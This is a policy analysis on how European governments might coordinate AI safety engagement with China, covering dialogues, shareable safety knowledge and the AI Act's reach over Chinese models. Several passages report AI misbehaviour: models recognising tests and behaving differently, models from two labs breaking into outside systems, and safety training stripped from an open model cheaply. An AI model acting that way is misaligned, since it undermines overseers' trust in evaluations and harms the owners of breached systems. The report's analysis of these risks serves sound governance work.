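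The declaration has produced few other public results. When Macron visited China in December 2025, the two governments cited it in the preamble to their *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but none of the statement's five points concerned AI. Cooperation on climate has gone further. A Franco-Chinese working group backed by eight Chinese ministries first met in May 2026, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026). The French government could ask for the same arrangement on AI.

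Britain has the best-staffed channel to China. It invited China to the Bletchley summit in 2023 despite opposition at home. A year later, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged the new government to open narrow talks on extreme risks. Singer took three subjects for the talks from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists: emergency preparedness, a framework for showing that models are safe, and independent research on verification.

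The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, led the Chinese delegation. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, listed officials from the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the science and industry ministries among its members. Almost every Chinese civilian body that matters for AI therefore took part, which few foreign governments have achieved.

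The dialogue produced little by comparison. According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides agreed to keep communicating, carry out a 2024 United Nations agreement on digital technology and help developing countries. The Chinese account mentions none of Singer's three subjects.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reported a meeting on 20 May 2026 with the same chairs, the same ministries and much the same outcome as the first. This could be a second round or a misdated account of the first. Two weeks later the foreign ministers met in Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry's record, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), does not mention a recent AI meeting. It reports that the British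 minister, Yvette Cooper, listed AI between energy and climate change as a field for deeper cooperation. The China-Britain Business Council (CBBC, 2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang had included AI in a similar list during Starmer's visit. Listing AI beside manufacturing and shipping suggests an interest in business more than safety.

By July 2026, Sun was the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, according to *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press* (2026) on the ministry's website. This has made the British contact more valuable in one respect, because British officials already know the person whose job is to coordinate China's AI diplomacy.

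Germany's best-known digital agreement with China is a memorandum on cross-border data transfers, which its digital minister signed with the CAC in June 2024. Such transfers matter to German carmakers in China. The memorandum was not an AI safety agreement, but it gave the German government a contact at the agency that registers Chinese AI models.

### Differences with Washington

The EU and the United States disagree about AI rules as well as about China. The EU has passed a binding law, while the second Trump administration began by undoing the previous administration's modest steps towards regulation. A joint demand that China make testing compulsory would therefore seem inconsistent, because testing is voluntary in the United States.

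Coordinating with the United States on China is difficult partly because American policy keeps changing. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) traces the changes. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again, reportedly for a 15 percent fee and in connection with a deal on rare earths. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the better H200 for a 25 percent fee. In between, a proposed widening of American controls led China to restrict rare earth exports worldwide, which hurt European manufacturers that had no part in the dispute.

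The United States can undercut Europe just as Spain undercut France and Germany in the example. If a European government makes a benefit conditional on Chinese safety measures and the American government offers something similar for a fee, China has no reason to meet the condition. Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in a deal with China. Cheung (2026), in a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, points out that Trump talked with Xi for nine hours in May without seriously raising Europe's concerns.

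Calcara and Meyers find no clear EU position on China, and they think a grand transatlantic agreement on AI is unfeasible for now. They recommend regular talks to avoid surprises and joint planning for how China might retaliate. Both are sensible because they would help even if Europe and the United States continued to disagree. European governments should also ask the American government to tell the country concerned at once if it sends or receives an alert about an AI incident involving machines in Europe.

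### The safety institutes and the United Nations

The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and began presenting it as a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Institutes also do much of the work through bilateral agreements. UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*, written by a British minister, cites the agreement that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024.

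China was not a founding member, and its position on joining is ambiguous. Chinese organisations set up the China AI Safety and Development Association partly in the hope of an invitation, yet Chinese diplomats want the United Nations to be the main forum. Admitting China would give its experts regular contact with their foreign counterparts. It would also make members less frank, because a Chinese delegate would be present when they compared findings about weaknesses in Chinese models or their own. The members could instead hold occasional sessions with Chinese laboratories on a single hazard and keep their ordinary meetings closed.

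Representatives of more than 170 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that runs the ICT dialogue with China, spoke for the EU and all its members. His statement, published by the EEAS as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), backed an independent scientific panel on AI and called for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". It shows that 27 governments can agree on a message about AI, though agreement was easy because the statement placed no specific obligations on anyone.

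The G20 is small enough for harder bargaining and includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its coming G20 presidency to seek safeguards against loss of control, and accepts that this would need the support of both powers.

### Two rival clubs

European governments face an awkward choice over the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and Pax Silica, although neither is mainly about the safety of frontier models. China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and has since launched it in Shanghai. The United States announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. That is doubtful because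 China's proposal came first, but the perception still affects how each government treats members of the other's initiative.

Sweden and Greece had joined Pax Silica by April 2026, but the EU had not. Calcara and Meyers could not tell whether Washington had excluded the EU or most member states had chosen not to join. The Dutch government hesitated to join an American-led body that bypassed Brussels. The Dutch decision matters more than most other countries' because the government licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

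A European government can join Pax Silica to secure its supplies of minerals and chips without adopting American policy on AI talks, provided it tells the Chinese government this. The case for joining WAICO is weaker, since membership would add to China's influence over the rules, but observers could attend its technical meetings with little downside. Governments should consult the rest of the EU before joining either group, because Europe would have little influence in either if only a few of its countries joined each.

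### Would a common front end the talks?

Chinese leaders may see any agreement among Western governments as containment, whatever it covers. Xiao argues that imposing new sanctions just before a dialogue damages the talks. Cheung warns that when Europeans talk about defending a liberal order, they help Chinese officials argue that the West imposes its own interests on others. If Beijing decided that European safety conditions were an extension of American chip policy, it could stop sending its technical experts.

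That is a good argument against joint declarations that mix AI safety with chips and Taiwan, but a much weaker one against three governments asking the same question in separate meetings. Europe can also make the same demands of American companies. If OpenAI had to publish the same kinds of test results as DeepSeek, China could hardly call the requirement containment.

Cheung would go further and describe European concerns as problems shared with China. AI suits this approach because Xi has publicly warned about loss of control. But friendly language achieves little by itself. Cheung concedes that European goodwill has not persuaded China to do as much about the war in Iran as Europe hoped.

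British experience suggests that China can tolerate some criticism. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. A Chinese spokesperson replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety (Global Times, *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, 2026), but did not announce an end to the talks. A month later Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for cooperation with Beijing on AI crisis hotlines (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026). China's response to her proposal will be a better test than its complaint in November, because China would lose almost nothing by ending a dialogue that has produced so little.

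### Acting without all 27 members

The other objection is that Europe will wait for unanimity and end up with no policy. Any member state might block a common position on China to protect an investment. The EU's treaties let a government abstain without blocking the others, but this helps only if the government is willing to abstain.

Most coordination does not need a common position; two ministries can exchange notes without one. Even a red line needs agreement only among the governments that could offer China a substitute for what another withholds. For advanced chip-making machines, these are mainly the Netherlands, where ASML builds them, and Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts. For knowledge about testing, they are the few governments with skilled evaluators, including Britain outside the EU. Access to the European market involves every EU member, but the AI Act already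 applies in all of them.

Governments left out of a small group may resent it, and China can reward them for staying out with investment or a state visit. The group should therefore show its terms to every EU member and let others join. As a first step, officials in Paris, Berlin, London and Brussels could keep a shared list of what each plans to offer China on AI, and give each other ten working days' notice before making an offer. This would prevent governments from undercutting each other by accident, though any of them could still go ahead over its partners' objections.

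## What safety knowledge can be shared

European governments need a way to tell harmless offers from dangerous ones before they can compare what each plans to offer China. This is hard with safety knowledge because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a government that explains how it tests for a danger may reveal what its own models can do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety technique that also makes models more useful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those the raters preferred. This helps models refuse dangerous requests, but it also made them follow instructions well enough for companies to sell them.

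### What could go wrong

The most detailed analysis is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). It examines the risks that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, leak secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so the paper is a better guide to Western fears than to Chinese ones.

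A rival could gain a lot from learning how to test AI models. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they collect tricks that improve its performance. One was telling the model to "think step by step", which some developers later added to their models' standing instructions. Developers can also use a good test as a target, so a laboratory that wanted a model to design pathogens could measure its progress with a pathogen test.

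Experts can also give away secrets without meaning to. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure". Researchers who estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak, so discussing their estimates could expose those weaknesses. Even a question can be revealing, since an American expert who asks about an unusual kind of attack has probably seen it.

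This problem gets worse as the technology gets more complicated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In the early 1960s the United States could describe its first coded locks to the Soviet Union because they were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Many AI safeguards are more complicated, since developers create them during training and cannot easily describe them without also describing the training.

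Joint work also creates opportunities for spying and sabotage. Someone who helps write software for checking compliance with an agreement could hide a flaw in the software and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing such software in public and paying outsiders to find its faults. They also note that governments and companies use standards talks to favour their own products.

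Their paper leaves out the risk of conferring legitimacy. A foreign institute that signs a joint statement on AI *anquan* could appear to endorse China's political tests as well as its safety tests. According to a China Focus student essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or the government's. The legitimacy risk is usually the easiest to limit, because the foreign side can refuse to sign vague wording.

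### Four areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of technical work against their list of risks. They ran no experiments and gave no numerical scores, so the results are the reasoned judgement of specialists.

They thought research on verification was among the easier areas to share, because it develops ways to check claims that developers have already made. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used, for example, would not improve the model. The risk rises if inspectors enter a data centre and see its security systems, or if researchers need detailed knowledge of a chip.

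Shared protocols were the other area where cooperation was easier. These are written procedures for tasks like reporting an incident or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Both sides mostly write down what they already know, so neither gains much capability.

Bucknall and colleagues thought infrastructure and evaluation were harder areas for cooperation, but did not advise against either. Researchers can use a shared computing cluster to train a harmful system as well as to study safety. Cooperating on evaluation can expose testing techniques and national weaknesses, though tests for biased or false answers carry little of this risk. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

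The paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas, and an area that is safe to cooperate on could still be useless. Sharing protocols is probably more useful than it seems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of scientists, companies and officials, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A Chinese developer that adopted ordinary good practice might therefore reduce more risk than one that received a new discovery.

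Later work has mostly built on the paper without testing its ratings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites it as evidence that geopolitical rivals can cooperate substantially. The Singapore agenda cites it for the idea of "areas of mutual interest" and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share information about air safety. But the agenda counts some risk evaluations among these areas, while Bucknall and colleagues placed evaluation in the harder group. Bucknall and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, contributed to both the paper and the agenda, so the agenda is not independent support for the paper.

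The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, would go further and have the two governments declare the latest research on aligning and controlling AI a public good to be shared openly. Publication would at least remove the need to vet each recipient. But a rule that broad would also cover new alignment techniques that make AI systems more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did.

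### Sorting what governments might offer

The table applies these risks to individual items, ordered roughly from safest to most dangerous to share. Nearly every item has a part that experts could share and a part they should withhold.

| Item | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident taxonomies | Categories, severity levels and reporting forms | Details of a weakness that nobody has repaired |
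| Security of model weights | General standards for storage and encryption | The layout of one company's defences |
| Interpretability research | Findings about models anyone can download | Findings that show how to improve an unreleased model |
| Evaluation methods | Statistics, test design and general software | Tricks that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities |
| Test results | Faults in the other side's published models | What one's own unreleased models can do |
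| Safeguards against biological misuse | Ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA | Lists of the material that developers remove from training data |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Software repairs and advice on monitoring | Unrepaired flaws, or the model that found them |

A shared taxonomy of AI incidents would be the best first project. The planned American-Chinese alert channel needs one anyway, and writing it would only require agreement on terms and thresholds.

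Security standards for model weights are also fairly harmless to share. International cryptography standards are a precedent, since countries follow them while keeping their own systems secret. But intelligence agencies may not want the other side's laboratories to be secure, and Chinese developers that publish their weights have less use for such standards.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. European and Chinese researchers could do this together on an open-weight model, so neither side would have to reveal a private one. A result that explains why a model deceives its users might also help a developer find out why it fails at mathematics, and nobody can reliably predict whether it will before doing the research.

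Companies find it hard to exchange even test results. The safety newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are in San Francisco and answer to the same government, so a similar arrangement with a Chinese company would be harder.

In biology, methods for screening DNA orders are the safest knowledge to share because screening protects people whichever AI model an attacker uses. Details about filtering training data are riskier to share. Developers need to know that filtering works, but a precise list of what is removed would help someone looking for dangerous knowledge.

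In cyber defence, sharing the fix for a software flaw is safer than sharing news of the flaw before it is fixed. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so a European researcher who warns a Chinese company about a flaw in widely used software may be warning the Chinese state before anyone has fixed it. Sharing access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds unknown software flaws, is not possible for now. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it.

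### Would 25 percent safer be worth 2 percent more capable?

Before officials could apply Sheehan's example of a technique worth sharing, they would have to decide what its two percentages measure.

Suppose the technique reduces the share of test requests for which a model gives dangerous help from 4 percent to 3 percent, a 25 percent improvement. Suppose it also raises the share of hard science questions the model answers correctly from 70 percent to 71.4 percent. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need to give each version of the model about 5,300 requests to detect the first change reliably and about 16,600 questions to detect the second. They could use fewer if they gave both versions the same questions. But in a small trial, they would be more likely to miss the gain in capability than the gain in safety.

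Accurate percentages could still mislead. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 96 percent of the time, so it completes 13 percent of attacks. If a safety technique also makes the model 2 percent better at each step, it completes 35 percent. Even if the technique means a quarter fewer attackers get past the safeguards, those who do are 2.7 times as likely to succeed, so the number of successful attacks doubles. If the harm came from single answers instead, the same technique would reduce it by nearly a quarter. Sheehan's rule therefore works for only some hazards, and it is most likely to fail for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

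The safety figure may also make a model look safer than it is, because some models recognise a test and behave differently during it. According to the Singapore agenda, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, noticed this so often in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

It is not obvious who should make this judgement. Developers understand their techniques best but have a commercial interest in the answer. A joint panel of American and Chinese experts could not assess a technique until someone had explained it, and by then the Chinese side would have it. The government making the offer must therefore decide alone, with advice from its own model testers and intelligence agencies. It could ask two questions about a technique. If Chinese laboratories already know it, sharing it would give away little. If developers at home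 use it to improve their products, 2 percent is probably an underestimate.

### What the scientists' dialogues have produced

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving its creators. In Venice that September, they asked states to make developers show that their systems would not cross such lines. They also suggested making market access depend on meeting global standards. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces part of the Venice statement.

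The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Private foundations pay for it, which helped it continue through a trade war and two changes of American president. In August 2024 the two teams published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side.

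The Singapore meetings bring in more people who build and regulate models. Contributors to the 2026 agenda included employees of Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and someone from the European AI Office. The office's staff can therefore already meet Chinese engineers at these meetings without a diplomatic agreement.

There is much less evidence that any of this changed what governments do. The strongest evidence is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings (2025) pointed out that its dialogue with Tsinghua had already identified the same principle as common ground. The organisers may have helped, but they have an obvious interest in thinking so, and MacCarthy and Schonander believe each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part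 in the dialogue, makes the smaller claim that outside experts have the time officials lack to develop ideas, and that governments can deny any connection with the results.

The scientists' red lines have had a mixed reception in China. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), proposals on loss of control are likely to make little progress despite Xi's warnings about it, and cooperation against criminals using AI for cyberattacks or weapons is more promising. The three subjects missing from the Chinese account of Britain's 2025 dialogue also came from the Venice statement.

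The China Focus essay blames a lack of connections between researchers and officials. For example, nobody has the job of passing the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the American standards institute. The essay suggests appointing people to link the dialogues with that institute and with TC260, the Chinese standards committee. This would cost little, and officials could see within a year whether either body had used a definition from the glossary.

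### European research ties and research security

Ordinary university research has transferred far more knowledge than these dialogues have. MERICS's *AI entanglements* counted 36,951 English-language papers on AI from 2017 to 2022 with authors at both European and Chinese institutions. Almost half involved Britain, and by 2021 more than a fifth of British AI papers had a Chinese co-author. About half of the joint papers disclosed their funding, and Chinese sources funded 80 percent of those.

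Researchers at institutions controlled by or closely tied to the Chinese military worked on 16,386 of the papers, or 44 percent. Many of these papers were about subjects such as medicine or the environment, so the figure overstates the danger, but others were plainly risky. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a Chinese military university published a method for extracting data from satellite and aerial images, which can help weapons find targets. A researcher in Huddersfield worked on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video with a university that runs joint laboratories with China's police ministry.

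These older papers covered AI in general, but they influenced the rules a joint safety project would face. MERICS's *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China* describes how the EU gained the power in 2021 to exclude foreign partners from its Horizon Europe research programme in exceptional cases. Since 2023, organisations based in China have been ineligible for the programme's innovation actions, the projects closest to the market. A Council recommendation of May 2024 asks governments and universities to assess the risks of foreign partnerships case by case. It applies to every country and is not binding.

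EU export law applies to researchers but exempts basic research and information that is already public. A European scientist can therefore usually publish a safety test without a licence, but may need one to coach a Chinese laboratory privately if the coaching involves controlled technology.

MERICS recommends examining the subject of each project as well as the partner. A European university could then work with Tsinghua on a taxonomy of AI incidents but refuse a project on recognising objects from the air. Banning work with every Chinese university that has military ties would be simpler to enforce, but it would end most of the useful contact. Tsinghua, for example, does military AI research and trains students from the armed forces, but it also hosts the dialogue with Brookings.

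## Access to the European market as a condition

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and under the AI Act it can set terms for Chinese AI companies that want to sell to them. It does not need an agreement with the Chinese government to do this. The terms bind only companies, so the EU cannot use the Act to make a Chinese ministry publish its tests or answer a hotline.

### When a Chinese model enters the market

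The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its offices are (Mondaq, *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*). Giving the model away also counts if it is part of a commercial activity (SpringLex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), treat a model as on the market once its developer sells access to it or posts the weights in a public repository. Building the model into the developer's own chatbot for European users has the same effect, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A Chinese laboratory with no European office can therefore come under the Act by publishing a model's weights.

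Some developers try to stay outside the EU market. Tencent, for example, has released several of its Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product anyway becomes the model's legal provider and takes on the developer's duties. This should deter most businesses from using these models, but it will not deter criminals.

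### What the developer must do

The duties depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread across the EU from the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
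| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The exemption in Article 53 applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and explains the architecture. It does not apply to models with systemic risk. Article 54 exempts developers from appointing a representative under the same conditions.

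A non-EU developer must appoint its representative before the model goes on the market. The AI Office can send questions to this person or firm instead of to a developer in Hangzhou. Under *Article 54*, a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office may therefore learn of suspected violations from a representative inside the EU, though the developer pays that representative.

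In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left these duties in place. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The 10^25 line

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

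operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the trained numbers the model uses for each token, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model underlying R1. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so R1, the Chinese model that caused the most alarm in Europe in early 2025, was probably exempt from the Act's strictest duties.

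Chinese developers have had to economise on compute because of American chip controls, so a fixed compute threshold will tend to miss their models more often than American ones of similar ability. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold. It may consider factors such as test results or the model's reach, which it can presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Anonymous downloads don't count towards that number, so the Commission would have to rely more on tests for open-weight models.

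A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, and either the developer or its representative must answer. It can test a model itself or hire experts to test it. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model, and it can make a developer's promises legally binding. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

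The two maximums are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A laboratory with a lower turnover would risk a fine of at most €15 million. Alibaba, with a turnover of about 1 trillion yuan a year, could face a fine of more than €3.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

The July amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as DeepSeek's chatbot. For these systems, the office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. It can inspect only "premises, land or property located in the Union", so this power is of little use against a company that has only a representative there. The EU's general law on product safety gives the office a more useful power. If a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the office can make internet companies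 restrict access to it.

### The record so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were on the first list of signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in August 2025. No Chinese company was on the list, and there is no public sign that one has joined since. A developer can legally refuse to sign, but must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Chinese developers also stayed away from a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang suggests that if developers promote their open models in Europe, the Chinese government may restrict the export of weights, but if they hold back, European regulators will examine them case by case.

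The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. The Asian recipients probably include at least one Chinese company, but none has confirmed receiving the questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

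The Commission has directed its public pressure at American companies. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, the Commission found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them further questions, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission has not publicly opened a case against a Chinese developer under the Act.

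### What regulators obtained from DeepSeek

Regulators have already used other laws against DeepSeek's app, mostly over privacy. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights.

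Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop sending users' data to China unlawfully or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so the next month Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies then had to consider removing it, but the decision was theirs.

Regulators have had more success when DeepSeek wanted to stay in a market. South Korea suspended downloads of the app in February 2025, and they resumed in April after the company revised its privacy terms. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case when DeepSeek accepted binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. DeepSeek could make these changes easily, so they are weak evidence that a Chinese developer would delay a model or rebuild its safeguards to keep European customers.

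Several governments have also banned DeepSeek from official use, including Australia, which barred it from government devices in February 2025, and the Czech Republic, which barred it from public administration that July. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The exemption makes sense if the worry is espionage, since a local copy sends nothing to China, but a local copy is just as capable as the hosted version of helping someone make a weapon.

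### One model, five places to run it

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training the model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The company plans to publish the weights and also offer Europeans a chatbot and paid access to the model.

The company should notify the Commission as soon as it has settled the training plan, and before release it must appoint a representative, evaluate the model and prepare its documentation. If it does all this but its tests for biological misuse look too limited, the AI Office could invite it to talks and ask it to keep the weights private until European testers have tried the model. The company could offer to commit to this, and the Commission could then make the commitment binding.

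If the company publishes the weights anyway, European testers can download the model and examine it without anyone's permission. Suppose they find that it gives useful help with pathogens once its safeguards are removed, and the Commission orders the company to withdraw the model.

| Where the model runs | What the EU can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chatbot and paid service | Fine the developer, or have internet companies restrict access | Most Europeans lose access |
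| A European company's product | National authorities can act against an unsafe product | Works if they know which model is inside |
| A European cloud service | Warn the service; the withdrawal order itself binds only the developer | The service will probably remove the model to protect its business |
| A downloaded copy on a private computer | Prosecute a crime after it happens | The copy keeps working |
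| A system used only inside China | Nothing under the Act | No effect |

Authorities may not know which model a European product uses, because the product's maker may not know either. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators worry businesses are adopting "open-source" software without realising how much of it depends on Chinese models. A company that knows which model it uses but cannot get proper documentation from the developer can complain through a European Commission channel that opened in July.

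The person who removes the safeguards would usually fall outside the Act's rules for model developers. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Here the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

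The EU therefore has the most influence before the weights are public, and it should concentrate its effort then. A fine after release would mainly affect the company's next release. Pre-release testing also helps people outside Europe, because the company publishes the same file for everyone. But a developer that cares little about European revenue could exclude the EU in its licence, as Tencent did, and publish on the same day, and the file would still reach Europe within minutes.

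The Act also doesn't reach models that a laboratory keeps for itself, because its duties mostly depend on a model being offered to Europeans. Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers this summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell products and have offices in Europe. The EU would be even less likely to learn of an incident involving an unreleased Chinese model.

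### Writing requirements into standards

A technical standard could bring Chinese and European practice closer without either government making a concession. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the obligations that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, developers can use the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance.

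European standards bodies often adopt texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where Chinese companies and officials sit on the AI committee. A test method agreed there could enter European law as a harmonised standard, and China could adopt it through its standards committee TC260. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on goods encourage governments to base technical requirements on international standards, so a requirement based on such a method would be harder to attack as protectionist.

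Labelling is a good subject to start with because one format could satisfy both Chinese and EU rules. Since September 2025 China has required hidden labels in AI-generated files, and since August 2026 the EU has required marks that software can read. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities could specify how many times testers try each task, which tools they give the model and how they report failures. A Chinese developer could then run one set of tests for both regulators.

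Testers can use a standard of this kind to measure a danger, but governments must still decide how much danger is acceptable. Standards are also slow to write. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the supporting standards were late, and frontier models change faster than those systems do. Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, so the text may favor Huawei or Google over the public. European governments could pay independent testers to attend.

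### Equal treatment and retaliation

WTO rules generally require the EU to treat Chinese services no worse than those of other foreign countries, with exceptions for security and public safety. The AI Act fits these rules fairly well, because DeepSeek and OpenAI have the same duties and the Commission sent its best-known questions to American companies. China would have a stronger complaint if the AI Office demanded more from Chinese developers simply because they were Chinese, or closed the market until Beijing changed its policy. Market access is therefore a poor reward for meeting the government benchmarks that Stec recommends.

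European governments have more freedom to set conditions on public purchasing, because China has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement. A European ministry could refuse to buy any model, Chinese or American, whose developer had not published its tests for dangerous capabilities.

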